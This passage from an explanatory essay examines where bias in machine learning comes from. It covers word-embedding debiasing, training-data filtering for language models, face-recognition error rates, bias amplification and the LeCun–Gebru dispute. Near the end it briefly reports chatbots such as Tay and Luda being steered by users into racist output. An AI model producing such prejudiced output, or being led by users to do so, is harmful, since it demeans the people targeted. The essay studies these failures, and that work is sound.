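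Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 analogies to be stereotyped before hard debiasing and 6% afterwards. The program now completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on three standard tests of similarity and analogies barely changed, with the largest fall from 54.5 to 54.1. This seems to refute the strong form, since most of the stereotyped analogies were gone and the vectors performed almost as well as before.

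#### What hard debiasing leaves behind

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that most of the prejudice remained after hard debiasing. The Google News vectors have 300 dimensions, and hard debiasing removes only one of them from neutral words, so the distances between those words change little. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and far from words that were associated with men before debiasing.

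The researchers took the 500 most female and 500 most male words in the original embedding, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then used a standard program to sort the words' debiased vectors into two groups, without giving it any information about gender. The groups matched the words' original gender 92.5% of the time. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict the original gender of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right half the time in both tests.

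| | Sorting into two groups | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Google News vectors | 99.9% | 98.25% |
| The same after hard debiasing | 92.5% | 88.88% |
| Ordinary GloVe vectors | 100% | 98.65% |
| Gender-neutral GloVe | 85.6% | 96.53% |

Zhao and colleagues' method, Gender-neutral GloVe, pushes information about gender into the last number of each vector during training, so that a developer can delete that number afterwards. It did no better overall. Gonen and Goldberg repeated three gender tests from Caliskan and colleagues, using first names to represent men and women, and still found significant stereotypes in both kinds of debiased vectors.

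Some of this structure isn't prejudice. The most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male ones included "rookie" and "training camp". A program that could only tell sport from clothing and childbirth would sort many of these words correctly by gender. Hall Maudslay and colleagues make a similar point about "engineer" and "car", which both lean male but are related for other reasons. Removing every such similarity would also remove a lot of ordinary knowledge.

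But the similarities can do harm wherever they come from. Gonen and Goldberg call stereotyped analogies "party tricks" and worry more about programs whose input never includes the word "she". A program that learned from prejudiced hiring decisions could penalize a word typical of women's résumés, and then penalize similar words too. Amazon's team had the same problem with its hiring tool.

Other studies also found that editing the vectors only partly removes the associations. When Sutton and colleagues removed the direction between "himself" and "herself", the gap between male and female names in their association with work and family shrank by 37.5% for the original names and by 66% for the longer list. The occupations' scores no longer correlated significantly with British employment figures. Swinger and colleagues found that names in the debiased Google News vectors still fell into male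 and female groups, but that the most gendered groups had far fewer significant associations with other words.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared editing vectors with editing text. In one version of hard debiasing, they also equalised their 2,500 pairs of names. On Wikipedia, the WEAT scores for mathematics and science fell from above 1.5 to slightly below zero, but a measure of how cleanly words previously associated with men and women separated into groups fell by only 1%. A developer relying on the WEAT would have concluded that the problem was solved. Swapping names in the text reduced the separation measure by 39% on Wikipedia and 58% on newswire, but a classifier could still recover the former gender association of 88.9% of the words on Wikipedia.

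Hard debiasing also removed information it should have kept. On questions such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to what?", the best version's error rate rose from 8.7% to 18.8% on Wikipedia and from 9.3% to 27.1% on newswire. Swapping words in the text slightly improved the answers.

The unchanged test scores that Bolukbasi and colleagues reported are therefore weak evidence against the strong form, because their method hid more of the prejudice than it removed. The text-swapping results are better evidence, because those vectors lost much of the hidden structure while their agreement with people's judgements of word similarity fell only from 0.385 to 0.380 on newswire. But none of these studies fully removed the associations from an embedding, so the strong form hasn't been fully tested.

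### Filtering the text for large language models

Many developers of large language models filter their training text. The results suggest that filtering works much better for some things than for others.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep a model from learning facts related to biological weapons. Their program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. In the strictest version, they deleted every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. In another, they used a small classifier in a later stage to keep some harmless documents that had been flagged. They trained models with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers from scratch, with and without filtering.

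The filtered models did about as well as the others on general knowledge, but on one of the two tests of dangerous biology they did no better than chance. They also learned little dangerous biology when the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining, whereas filtering remained effective for as many as 10,000. The filtered models could still use dangerous facts included in the prompt.

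This success with data selection may not carry over to prejudice. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic content, and these did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. The researchers speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require particular knowledge. Gender stereotypes seem closer to toxicity, because a model can learn them from ordinary sentences in any document, not only from specialized papers that a developer can delete, such as those about viruses.

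Filtering out toxic text also has a drawback. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), the models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language but were the worst at recognising it. A model that can't recognise abuse works poorly for moderation, and it may fail to detect when its own reply is offensive.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further by adding toxic text on purpose. They trained small language models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus posts from 4chan, the message board whose users attacked Tay. They varied the share of 4chan text from zero to 25%. As that share grew, the untreated models became more toxic, as expected under both the inheritance claim and the data-selection claim.

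The researchers then corrected the models with a technique that resembles hard debiasing. They found directions in the model's internal numbers that corresponded to toxicity, and pushed the numbers away from those directions while the model was generating text. With this correction, toxicity fell and then rose as the share of 4chan text in the training data increased, so the best results came from models trained on some 4chan text.

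Li and colleagues think a model that rarely sees toxic text has no distinct representation of toxicity, so the direction for toxicity overlaps with unrelated ideas, and pushing against it damages them too. In a miniature model, they found that rare patterns overlapped more with others. In larger models, simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the internal numbers more accurately when the models had been trained on 4chan, but only by about one percentage point on average.

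If this holds for bigger models, the cleanest corpus is not always the best choice, even for a developer who only wants a polite model. But the study measured toxicity with a tool that scores rude and hateful language, and that tool would not detect a model's assumption that every nurse is a woman.

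## What designers and learning procedures add to the data

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a programmer in New York, found that Google's new Photos app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google said it was "appalled", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* (2015). There is no evidence that the program learned the label from people who use it as a racist insult, the way Lee Luda reused somebody's expression of disgust. Google gave a more mundane explanation.

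The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015) reports that Yonatan Zunger, the chief architect of Google's social products, mentioned obscured faces and the need to process contrast differently for different skin tones. Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* quotes his tweet saying that the program had failed to detect a face at all in some photos. ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) reports that he also said the app had labelled people of all races as dogs.

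Calling a White person a dog is the same kind of mistake as calling a Black person a gorilla, and is less offensive only because of a history that the program had no information about. But Zunger's remark about contrast suggests that the program may have made more mistakes on people with dark skin. The 2015 reports give no error rates, but two researchers later measured them for similar products.

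### Missing examples

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that judge from a photo whether someone is a man or a woman. They used photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. These are the programs' error rates:

| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
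|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

An error rate of 35% is remarkably bad for a commercial product, given that tossing a coin would be wrong half the time. Neither skin colour nor sex alone explains it, since Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, and all three programs did far better on lighter-skinned women than on darker-skinned women.

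The likely cause is that the programs' training data had too few pictures of darker-skinned women. This is an inference, because Buolamwini and Gebru examined two public collections of faces that researchers used for testing, not the companies' own training data. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one collection and 86.2% of the other. A company that relied on such a test would barely notice the problem, because if 7% of the faces belonged to darker-skinned women, a 35% error rate for them would add only about 2.5 percentage points to the overall error rate.

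Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later retested the same three companies' programs and found that all of them made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. Prospect reports that such programs do better on darker faces when they have better data. IBM built a new dataset partly from Bollywood films. Google allegedly sent contractors to American cities to photograph dark-skinned homeless people in exchange for $5 gift cards, so collecting the missing examples can also do harm.

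Missing examples are a different fault from prejudiced ones. A face program, like the smile detector that Suresh and Guttag imagined, improves when its makers add the missing pictures, because a photo of a dark-skinned woman labelled "woman" is a good example. Adding more grades from the panel at St George's would not have helped, because they would have repeated the panel's prejudice.

Gender Shades is therefore good evidence for the data-selection claim but provides little evidence about the inheritance claim. Prejudice may also have contributed to the shortage, for example by influencing whose pictures newspapers and websites choose to publish, but a company can fix the shortage without waiting for them to change.

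### When a program exaggerates its data

A program can also be more skewed than the data it learned from, which researchers call amplification. Zhao, Wang and colleagues studied a program that labels the activity in a picture and the person doing it in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017). Men were 33% of the cooks in the training pictures, but the trained program labelled only 16% of the cooks in new pictures as men.

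The program scores how well each activity fits the picture and also scores each pairing of an activity with a person. It then picks the combination with the highest total. This helps when part of the picture is unclear. If somebody is cooking, for example, the blurry thing in their hand is probably a spatula. But the same procedure favours "woman" whenever the cook is hard to make out.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 67 of 100 pictured cooks are women, and that the program can tell the cook's sex in only half of the pictures of women and half of the pictures of men. About 16 or 17 of the 50 clear pictures will show men. For the other 50, the most accurate strategy is to answer "woman" every time, which is right 67% of the time. Answering "woman" for a random 67% of the unclear pictures would preserve the proportions in the data, but it would be right only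 56% of the time. A program that minimizes mistakes will therefore report about 16.5% men, almost exactly what Zhao and colleagues found. The real program is more complicated, so the close match is partly luck.

A system that always chooses the most likely answer produces rare answers even less often than they appear in its training data. This can make male cooks rarer in a system's output, but it also made the chatbots that Henderson and colleagues trained less offensive, because slurs were rare in the data.

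#### How large the effect was

Zhao and colleagues measured amplification by how much the share of the sex more common in each activity rose from the training data to the program's answers. For cooking, it rose from 67% to about 84%, or 17 percentage points. The average over 212 activities was five points. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, but those that were already lopsided tended to become more so. Men were 88% of the people tuning something in the training pictures and 100% in the program's answers. For serving, the share of men fell from 40% to 12%.

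The average was similar for a second program, which names the objects in a picture and the sex of the person. Knives, forks and spoons became more strongly associated with women, and keyboards and computer mice with men.

#### Correcting the answers

To reduce amplification, the researchers changed how the trained program chose its answers, without altering the program itself or the data. They required the share of men in each activity to stay within five percentage points of the share in the training data. No single picture can satisfy or break this rule, so the method has to consider all the new pictures together.

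It labels every picture in the usual way and checks the shares. If too many of the cooks are women, it adds a small penalty to the score for pairing cooking with women and labels everything again. After each round it updates the penalty:

new penalty = old penalty + step size × amount by which the share breaks the rule

The penalty can't fall below zero, and the method stops after 100 rounds or when no activity breaks the rule. Labels change only for pictures where "man" and "woman" had nearly equal scores, so the changes override little real evidence.

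| Program | Average amplification | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Activities, original | 0.042 | 24.14% |
| Activities, corrected | 0.025 | 24.01% |
| Objects, original | 0.040 | 45.40% |
| Objects, corrected | 0.021 | 45.38% |

The correction removed 40 to 50% of the amplification with almost no loss in performance, but it did not always reach its target. The share of men among the cooks rose only from 16% to 20%, well short of the 33% in the training data. Even a perfect correction would have left two female cooks for every male one, because the method treats the training data as the standard. It also assumes that the new pictures have the same mix of people as the old ones.

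### A better measure of amplification

A program might call people men because it sees a keyboard, or it might see keyboards that aren't there because it sees a man. The original measure can't tell these mistakes apart. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, proposed measuring them separately. For men and keyboards, they compare:

- how often the program reports a keyboard in pictures of men, and how often there really is one
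- how often the program reports a man in pictures with keyboards, and how often there really is one

By the original measure, the share of men in keyboard pictures had risen from 70% to 83%. Wang and Russakovsky found that the program reported too few keyboards in pictures of men, 0.20% instead of 0.32%. But when a picture contained a keyboard, the program reported a man 78% of the time instead of 70%. The fault was therefore in the guess about sex. A company could avoid it without new data by having the program write "person" instead of guessing.

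They also trained programs on pictures in which they had masked the people, and found that these programs relied more on the surroundings. The amplification from objects to sex rose from 0.027 with the people visible to 0.049 with them fully masked. This directly supports the idea that programs fall back on common pairings when their predictions are uncertain.

The original measure also failed to account for how many more men than women appeared in the data. The object pictures contained about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men appeared in 56% of the pictures with ovens, even though ovens were more common in pictures of women than in pictures of men. The measure therefore treated ovens as a male object. When the program exaggerated the link between ovens and women and left men out of oven pictures, the measure recorded a reduction in bias. The new measure avoids this by checking whether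 two things occur together more often than they would by chance. *DPA* (2024), a more recent proposal, keeps the distinction between the two directions.

These corrections weaken part of the original finding. The object program had labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted its cutoff so that it reported the right number of men overall. This alone cut the original measure of amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, while Zhao and colleagues' more elaborate method had cut it only to 0.021. The original measure can count exaggerated links with women as negative, so a score of 0.001 doesn't prove that every link was accurate. But much of the amplification for objects seems to have come from a badly chosen cutoff.

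*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found that amplification also varied with model size, the amount of training data and the length of training. Large models could amplify a skew, but models with too few adjustable numbers could amplify it even more. Developers normally choose these settings to make a program accurate, and the study suggests that they could also choose them to keep amplification low.

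### The dispute of June 2020

Yann LeCun set off a public argument about how much designers contribute to bias when he said of PULSE, a program from Duke University, that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." PULSE takes a blurred photo and searches through the faces that another program can draw for one that would look the same when blurred. It turned a photo of Barack Obama into a White face. VentureBeat reports that it did the same to Muhammad Ali, gave Samuel L. Jackson blond hair and gave Asian women White features.

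Timnit Gebru, one of the researchers behind *Gender Shades*, replied that "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias" and told LeCun to watch a tutorial she had given on the subject. Last Week in AI quotes her making the broader point that fairness is about society as well as datasets and mathematics. *How "Unbiased" AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, a letter written after the exchange, makes a similar point with a hypothetical program for lenders. The program learns from perfectly unbiased data but still does harm, because a lender can use its accurate predictions to exploit people.

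Others disputed LeCun's claim on technical grounds, in replies that The Gradient collected. Yoav Goldberg wrote that some systems are biased regardless of the data, that a completely unbiased dataset is practically impossible, and that systems amplify small biases. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that even with training data from the whole American population, the result would depend on how the program measures its errors. He wrote that minimising squared error would make almost everyone look White, while minimising absolute error might make more people look Black.

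El Mhamdi is right that the measure of error matters, but his example seems to be the wrong way round. Suppose that 100 faces fit a blurred picture equally well, and that on a scale from 0 to 1, 70 of them have a skin brightness of 0.8 and 30 have 0.3. The guess with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.65. The guess with the smallest absolute error is the median, 0.8, which ignores the darker faces completely. So with the same data, the designer's choice determines whether the minority has any influence on the answer. (PULSE itself worked differently.)

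In an answer more careful than his first remark, LeCun listed five sources of bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, its objective and how people use it. He wrote that seven years earlier, designers had chosen by hand which features of a picture a program should consider, and that those choices were a main cause of bias. Modern programs learn their own features from the raw picture, which he said leaves data as the main source. He added that choosing one standard type of network over another would not in itself favour one group of people. Charles Isbell replied that this view lets designers stop thinking about their own assumptions and makes everything depend on finding perfect data.

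The evidence on PULSE itself is mixed, because better data and a better search would both have helped. Its creators blamed unbalanced training data, as LeCun had. The Batch's *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room* reports that when they trained it on a more diverse dataset, its accuracy with respect to race was between 79 and 90%. But the artist Mario Klingemann used the same face-drawing program and got more non-white faces for the same blurred picture of Obama by starting the search from different random points. The program could therefore already draw such faces, but PULSE's search had missed them.

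Much of the argument was about manners. LeCun answered Gebru, an expert on the subject, with a 17-part explanation that ended by asking for a less emotional discussion, and many people found this condescending. Gebru stopped replying, and LeCun then left Twitter, as Synced (2020) reported.

### Hooker's argument about model design

In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), Sara Hooker of Google made a more systematic case against LeCun's position. She argued that fixing the data is often impractical because developers would have to know in advance which characteristics matter, such as race or age, and then label every example for them. Most large datasets have no such labels, and people may reasonably object to a company collecting them. Changing the design of a model can be easier.

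Design choices matter most for groups that are rare in the data. Hooker cites research showing that models learn rare and difficult examples late in training, so a developer who stops training early to save money mostly loses accuracy on those examples. Some privacy techniques add random noise during training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that these techniques reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English.

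Hooker's other main example is her own work on pruning, in which developers delete most of a model's adjustable numbers so it can run on a phone. For *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues trained models to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men only 0.85%. Deleting 95% of the numbers lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate at which the models wrongly called hair blond rose by 50% for men and 6% for women.

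These percentages exaggerate the difference, because the rate for men started very low. It rose from 0.93% to about 1.4%, while the rate for women rose from 4.1% to about 4.4%. The opposite mistake, overlooking blond hair, increased more for women. The error rate for both kinds of mistake combined rose by about a quarter for each sex. The result for age is more convincing. The error rate rose by 49% for older men and 8% for younger ones. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that longer training improved both accuracy and the measures of bias, so part of the damage may be avoidable.

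Hooker's examples show that designers can make a problem in the data better or worse. The data still matter, since pruning and early stopping would do less harm to blond men if the dataset contained more of them. LeCun could accept all of this and still call data the main source of bias, but that isn't very useful to a developer who can quickly change the model but not the data.

Differences between finished models are harder to interpret. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes a test by Rickman, who took 617 real records of people in long-term care, changed only the pronouns and other gendered words, and had language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described cognitive decline and fracture risk objectively for men but described them as emotional sensitivity and anxiety for women. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such gap. This is evidence against the strong form of the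 inheritance claim, because both models learned from human writing. It doesn't show whether the data or the design made the difference, because each company chose its own data and design.

### The world, the record and the model

Amplification compares a model with its training data, but those data may be a distorted record of the world. Wang and Russakovsky measured how a language model that fills in missing words paired occupations with "he" and "she". The same answers gave an amplification score of 0.137 compared with equal use of the two pronouns, 0.037 compared with Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training text, and −0.125 compared with American employment statistics. The model favoured "he" overall, which strengthened the stereotype for some jobs and weakened it for others, so the negative score doesn't mean its answers were fair.

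Most stereotypes about jobs are hard to separate from facts about the workforce. More women than men are nurses, for example, so data that links women with nursing may simply reflect that. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) identifies a clearer case, the stereotype that working women are younger than working men. According to the US census, there has been no systematic age difference between the two groups since 2009, so data that makes women look younger does not just reflect the workforce.

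Researchers collected Google Images results for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and had people judge the age and sex of the faces. The women looked younger than the men on average, as they did in pictures from Wikipedia. In sales, women were older than men in every census year that the researchers examined, but the men looked older in the pictures. The gap also exists for celebrities whose real ages are known, with women 6.5 years younger than men in pictures from IMDb, the film database. That gap is partly real, because the film industry prefers young actresses, but it doesn't show that women are younger than men in most jobs.

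To measure associations in text, Guilbeault and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The more strongly GPT-2 associated a social category with men, the more strongly it associated that category with old age, with a correlation of 0.87. Because the researchers measured the text through a model, any association GPT-2 had added would appear to come from the text. They found the same pattern in eight other models with different training data and methods, so GPT-2's own additions are less likely to explain all of it.

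They then tested a newer model, GPT-4o mini, by having it write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names in 54 occupations. It made the women on average 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them 0.9 years less experience. When asked to score the résumés, the model rated older applicants higher, and being older raised men's scores more than women's. But among young applicants, it scored women higher than men.

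When Guilbeault and colleagues say that ChatGPT amplifies the bias, they mean that it spreads the bias to more people. They did not compare the age gap in the résumés with the gap in the model's training text, so they can't say whether the model exaggerated the gap it had learned. It may even have reduced it. The gap in the résumés is much smaller than the gap among celebrities on IMDb, but the two measure such different things that the comparison proves little. A model that copied its training text exactly would have an amplification score of zero and would still misrepresent how old working women are.

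The record can also change what people believe about the world. In an experiment with 459 Americans, some participants found a picture of someone in a given occupation on Google Images and then estimated the average age of people who do that job. Those who had picked a woman gave estimates 5.5 years lower than those who had picked a man. Compared with the estimates of participants who had searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, estimates were 1.75 years lower after picking a woman and 0.64 years higher after picking a man. People who have seen such pictures also write some of the text that later models learn from, so a distortion could persist even if no model exaggerated it.

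## Whether a learned association is a vice

People normally call someone prejudiced because of what they believe about a group or how they treat its members. A word embedding that places "nurse" near "she" does not obviously do either, and a child who has noticed that most nurses are women has not mistreated anyone. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan nevertheless thought the association mattered. They held that a learner can't know what a word means without picking up associations like this one, which is the best argument anyone has made for the strong form of the inheritance claim.

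### "Bias is meaning"

The argument starts from the idea that to know what a word means is to know how people use it. People use words in ways that follow the regularities of their culture, and some of those regularities are prejudices, so a system that learns what words mean will learn the prejudices too. In their preprint of August 2016, Caliskan and colleagues wrote that "Bias is identical to meaning" and that nobody can use language meaningfully without bias.

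In *We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True (A Role for Consciousness)*, Bryson (2017) was most excited by the result about flowers and insects. The program had no experience of insects, but its vectors for them were near those for unpleasant words. Bryson concluded that people can tell each other how disgusting something is just by the way they talk about it. This went against the theory behind Bryson's early doctoral work on a robot, that understanding depends on having a body and experiencing the world.

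Hal Daumé, a computer scientist who studies language, liked the results but not the argument. In a comment on Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*, he wrote that he could not find a definition of meaning in the draft. The researchers seemed to him to treat "male" as part of the meaning of "doctor", while he would have called the link a correlation. If their definition of meaning included such correlations, "bias is meaning" was true by definition, and no experiment could have shown it.

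Bryson replied that it might be going too far to say that all bias is meaning, and defined the meaning of a term as "exactly the expectations you have for its use". In the 2017 post, Bryson denied that this definition was circular and pointed out that search engines use the same idea to find relevant pages.

Bryson is right that the definition isn't circular, because a program can count how people use a word without already knowing what it means. But Daumé's objection still applies to the experiment, which found prejudice in how people use words. That is a finding about meaning only if we accept the definition. Bryson came close to admitting this in August 2016, writing that gut reactions are part of a word's meaning "if we define meaning this way". The definition also seems too broad. Someone from a country where most nurses are men would have different expectations of the word "nurse",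 but would understand "The nurse took my temperature" as well as anyone else.

A more serious problem is that the argument moves from bias to prejudice. Another commenter, Tom Welsh, asked where the bias was in the statement that force equals mass times acceleration. The statement does contain bias in the sense that Caliskan and colleagues use, since "force" appears near "mass" far more often than near "poetry", and a program that missed this wouldn't have learned what the word means. But this bias is not a prejudice, and neither are most of the regularities that make up a word's meaning. A program might therefore be able to learn a language without prejudice even if it can't learn one without bias. Only experiments can settle whether it can, and the ones that swapped gendered words in the text suggest that a program can lose much of a prejudiced association without becoming noticeably less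 competent.

Learning a prejudiced association is also different from sharing the prejudice. Bryson mentions that people find it much easier to pair their right hand with "good" and their left hand with "bad" than the other way round, though for centuries almost nobody in Europe has believed that the left side of the body is bad. Bryson used this example to answer people who said that the study had proved prejudices true, but it also limits the preprint's argument. A system that learns a language may have to know the prejudices of the people who speak it, as a historian or novelist does, but the argument doesn't show that the system must agree with them.

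#### The change of title

The researchers dropped "necessarily" from the title for the version in *Science*, so it described what particular programs had learned rather than making a claim about every possible learner. They also changed "human biases" to "human-like biases", claiming only that the programs' biases resemble people's.

The journal version also left out the sentence that equated bias with meaning. There, Caliskan and colleagues wrote that the statistical contexts of words "capture much of what we mean by meaning", which allows for a meaning that doesn't include the prejudice. Bryson credited the journal's reviewers and editors with the improvements, and thought all three researchers were by then "slightly mortified" by parts of the preprint.

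Hanna Wallach, a Microsoft researcher who was not involved in the study, drew a more cautious lesson from it than either version does. She said in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* that as long as society is biased, programs trained on its data "will likely reproduce these biases". The evidence supports this weak form of the inheritance claim well.

### Perceiving and acting

In the preprint, Caliskan and colleagues describe AI as perception followed by action. An embedding belongs to perception, because it records how people talk. Debiasing, which they call "fairness through blindness", changes that record and leaves the program with an incomplete understanding of the world. They would rather leave the record alone and prevent bad behavior by separately controlling how the program uses it.

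They compared this to bringing up a child. Children may pick up stereotypes from the language around them, but adults also tell them that prejudice is bad, or that women once had to stay at home and no longer do. A machine that absorbed the language without this instruction could do much more harm than a child. (Bryson later pointed out that the study had shown only that children could learn prejudice from language, not that they do.)

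Phones already do something similar on a small scale. A phone's keyboard suggests the next word based on what people usually write, but Bryson notes that it will never complete some words. People use those words, but suggesting one by mistake would be embarrassing, so the developers added a rule against it.

In the journal version of their paper, Caliskan and colleagues call harmful associations "stereotyped" and use "prejudiced" only for actions based on them. A table of vectors can't be prejudiced in this sense, however unpleasant its associations are, because it doesn't act.

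#### Where a separate control works

Such a control is useful in translation, for example. The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he" or "she". When Caliskan and colleagues tried Google Translate, it turned "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire." into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." They repeated the test with 50 occupations. The program used "he" for most and "she" for about a quarter, and the gender associations in the word vectors almost perfectly predicted which pronoun it used.

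The translation program had to choose an English pronoun, and the occupation was the only clue to the person's sex in the Turkish sentence. Without the learned association, the program would have had to guess or use the same pronoun every time. A rule requiring it to offer both translations would solve the problem better than any change to the vectors.

Other associations are harder to judge. One of the preprint's arguments against debiasing is that it is "hard or impossible to specify algorithmically what is prejudiced", because ideas about prejudice vary over time and between cultures. For example, people associate mental illness with more negative things than physical illness, and it isn't obvious who should decide whether that association needs correcting. But whoever writes the rules of conduct faces the same difficulty. Scatter Lab restricted what Luda said with a list of banned words,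 but the bot still said that Black people "look creepy".

Developers who control how a program uses a learned association can set a different rule for each task. A hiring program can ignore the link between gender and occupation, while a historian's program can use it. A developer who removes the link from the vectors has to make the same decision for both programs.

Caliskan and colleagues also worried that an association can stay in use long after people have changed their minds about it, because companies often stop a program from learning once they release it. Bryson was more hopeful and wrote that if developers keep updating the embeddings, AI will improve as society does. AI would still be no better than the society it learns from, which is a low standard for a technology that employers were already using to read CVs.

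#### The case for correcting the vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues thought, mostly for practical reasons, that developers should use corrected vectors as much as possible. Researchers had written hundreds or thousands of papers about word embeddings and their uses without recognising how sexist the embeddings were. Developers who don't know about a problem are unlikely to write a separate rule to control it, but they might download corrected vectors.

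"Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" considered the objection that embeddings only reflect society, so people should debias society instead. It replied that society increasingly relies on computer systems that use embeddings, so correcting the embeddings could help a little, and that machines should at the very least not make existing biases worse. The paper accepted that the link between men and programming might contain useful statistics for some applications, but preferred to "err on the side of neutrality" because of the risk of discrimination.

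This argument would be strong if the correction worked, but the method hid most of the associations instead of removing them. A developer who downloaded the corrected embedding and stopped worrying about bias could therefore do more harm than one who knew the original was biased. The experiments on swapping words suggest that changing the training text works better, though few developers who download a finished embedding can do that.

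#### Who chooses the corrections

Another of Bryson's objections would apply even to a perfect correction. In a July 2016 blog post, Bryson asked who should decide how our language changes. Language mostly changes without planning, through fashion and necessity, though academics, newspaper editors or official bodies like the Académie française sometimes change it on purpose. If programs write with corrected meanings and people pick up their usage, technology companies will be setting the norms too.

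Bryson called this "injected subliminal cultural change" and preferred to use AI to measure a culture's biases, so that people could decide for themselves what to change. Another worry was that machines would be harder to understand if they didn't use words the way people do.

The concern is realistic, since Bolukbasi and colleagues' own method required someone to decide which words may keep a gender. They acknowledged that their choice was subjective and should ideally depend on the application.

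But somebody makes this choice under every approach. A company that writes rules of conduct also decides what is acceptable. A company that corrects nothing gives the most influence to whoever wrote the most text in the corpus, and nobody chose those people to set norms either. Rules do have the advantage that the public can read and debate them, which is much harder with a table of several hundred million numbers.

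### How writers on AI safety used the cases

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Several writers on alignment have treated the early cases of prejudice as examples of this problem, or as warnings of something worse.

#### Yampolskiy on Tay

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told TechRepublic that Tay's failure "was to be expected". He said that a system that learns from its users comes to reflect their behavior, so someone has to teach it what is inappropriate, as people do with children. Otherwise, it could end up "like a human raised by wolves". He also cited IBM's Watson, which had started to swear after learning the Urban Dictionary, a website of slang.

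In the same article, Louis Rosenberg, the founder of Unanimous AI, compared Tay to a parrot in a seedy bar that repeats bad words without understanding them. These comparisons differ greatly, because a person raised by wolves would have learned to live like a wolf, while the parrot has only learned some sounds. The parrot is the better comparison for Tay's worst tweets, but even a parrot has to remember a word before saying it, whereas Tay could repeat dictated text without learning anything.

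Later that year, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, listed Tay and Google's "gorillas" label among AI failures since 1959. They predicted that failures would become more frequent and more serious as AI became more capable. Once an AI could do many kinds of task as well as a person, they wrote, "hurt feelings will be the least of our concerns".

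They may be right about the future, but Tay is weak evidence for their prediction. They say their list leaves out failures with intentional causes such as hacking, but users deliberately made Tay post its worst messages. They conclude more generally that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it, which is also true of ordinary machines.

Their description of how learning goes wrong is more useful. A program can learn something that merely correlates with what its designers wanted. In an often-cited example, a program meant to recognise pictures of tanks learned to recognise the backgrounds instead. Amazon's hiring tool seems to have failed in a similar way. The company wanted good engineers, but the models favoured verbs more common on men's résumés.

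*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives an earlier classification of dangerous AI that covers deliberate human action, engineering mistakes and the influence of a system's surroundings. People have explained Tay's behavior in all three ways, blaming the trolls, the leftover command or the tone of Twitter. Because the incident has so many possible causes, we can't learn much from it about which one to worry about most.

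#### Christian on what people teach machines

Christian's popular 2020 book *The Alignment Problem* treats prejudiced programs as part of the alignment problem. Its examples include programs that filter résumés with a gender bias and bail and parole programs that appear to assess Black and White defendants differently. A reader's overview of the book, also titled *The Alignment Problem*, quotes Christian's description of the book's subject as "how exactly — and what exactly — we are trying to teach them".

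The health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied fits this description very well. Hospitals wanted to find the patients who most needed help, but the program learned to find the ones who would cost the most. Nobody needs to suppose that the program was hostile to Black patients, or had any attitude towards them, because it did what its designers had mistakenly specified.

The idea of a vice fits word embeddings less well, because nobody has given an embedding a task that it could fail at in this way. A blog review of *The Alignment Problem* (2021) says that a system trained on varied enough text is bound to learn that people expect doctors to be men. The reviewer adds that it is hard to use such a system without helping to perpetuate the stereotype, possibly for the same reasons that people perpetuate it. This is a reasonable worry about programs built on embeddings.

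#### Russell on learning without copying

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed building machines whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences, which they would learn by observing what people do. An obvious objection is that the machines would also learn to do the bad things people do.

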